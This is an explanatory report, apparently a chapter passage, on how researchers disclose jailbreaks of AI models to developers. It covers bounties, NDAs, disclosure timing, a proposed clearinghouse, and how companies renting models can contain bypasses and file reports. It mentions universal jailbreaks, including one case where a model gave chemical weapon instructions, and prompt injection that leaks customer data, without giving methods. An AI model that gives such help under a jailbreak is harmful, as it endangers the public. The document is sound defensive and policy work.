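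Severity ratings are of little use if reports never reach the developer. In August 2026, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers often have no safe way to submit reports. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several model families, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

They found that OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. Both ran bug bounties for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to apply and, if accepted, sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* accepts reports of universal jailbreaks from approved participants at any time and gives them free access to a model with its current filters.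 In an earlier round, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which it launched after the suspension, is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish the findings once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure rather than any difference in risk, since Anthropic keeps much tighter control over reports about biological and chemical weapons. Pressure is a plausible explanation, but biology may also justify more secrecy, because a leaked jailbreak could help someone obtain dangerous knowledge that no later fix can take back.

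Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes or had no suitable programme. Google directed people to the feedback buttons in its products, arguing that such problems need long-term work by several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method or track a report. They dispute Google's reasoning because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. SpaceXAI gave an email address. Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

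One unanswered email can't show how a company handles most reports. The companies' written rules are stronger evidence, and they support the main complaint. Participants in Anthropic's weapons bounty need the company's permission to discuss even jailbreaks that it has already fixed. OpenAI's NDA covers all prompts, outputs and findings. Researchers who find a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may therefore be unable to warn the others. For ordinary security flaws, however, Anthropic asks in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services report it to each of them.

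Developers may also have legal reasons to avoid knowing too much about their models' risks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a company's record of these risks could later help someone sue it for negligence. Anthropic's severity scale could also encourage silence, because a jailbreak scores lower on discoverability while its finder keeps it confidential.

Researchers have good reason to withhold the details of a serious jailbreak, at least until the developer has fixed it, because publishing a working prompt gives it to people who could not have found it themselves. With ordinary software, researchers traditionally kept a flaw secret for a few months before publishing it, so the vendor could prepare a fix. That may be too short for a jailbreak, because other developers' models may have the same weakness, variants may get past the fix, and developers cannot update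 copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

Complete secrecy also prevents customers from telling whether their supplier has a serious problem or how long it takes to fix one. After GAO withheld the methods it had used on four chatbots, outsiders couldn't check important parts of its findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a sensible compromise, in which an NDA protects full prompts and harmful answers but lets researchers describe their work in general terms once the problem is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected developers immediately. A public account could then name the model and give the number of attempts, the success rate and the date of the fix, which would give customers enough to act on without helping attackers much.

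Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer at once and publish how long each one takes to respond. It would hold working jailbreaks for many models, so it would need very good security. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has played a similar role for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the center. Developers already have a more limited information-sharing agreement, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in March 2025. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum's members to use it heavily and to publish how much they use it.

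### What the customer can fix

Most companies rent their model, so they can fix only part of the system themselves. The table shows which work falls to the company and which to the model provider in common cases.

| Problem | What the company can do itself | What it must ask the vendor to do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant answers questions outside its job | Change the system prompt or add a topic filter | Usually nothing |
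| The assistant reveals customers' data | Restrict the records it can open and the addresses it can write to | Usually nothing, though the vendor should hear about a new kind of injection |
| The vendor's filter misses a kind of harmful request | Add a filter of its own or switch off the feature | Retrain or adjust the filter |
| The model itself helps with dangerous requests | Check the answers before releasing them, or change models | Improve the model's refusal training |
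| Attackers may have used the bypass on other companies | Search its own logs | Search across customers and warn those affected |

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers takes on much of the work a vendor would otherwise do to fix a bypass. It can retrain the model or install a newer version, but nobody else will update its copy. If it bought the model as part of a finished product, the seller may be the only one who can change even the system prompt.

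A useful report to a vendor includes the model version, the time and ID of each request, the number of attempts and successes, and the harm that could result. The company should remove customers' data from the report and ask the vendor for a secure way to send the attack text. After the vendor announces a fix, the company should rerun its own tests.

Before signing a contract, a buyer should ask whether the vendor treats a jailbreak as a security flaw, since several large developers exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. The contract can name a contact, set a deadline for a first reply and require notice before the model changes. Anthropic has said it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, and will start deploying defences immediately after confirming a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate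 power grids or banking systems. A shop whose support assistant leaks information would fall far below that threshold, so it needs to be able to contain the problem without the vendor's help.

A company that depends on a hosted model also has to be able to manage without it. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access the same day. Companies should choose a replacement in advance and test their guardrails with that model too, because a system prompt and filters that work well with one model may leave gaps with another.
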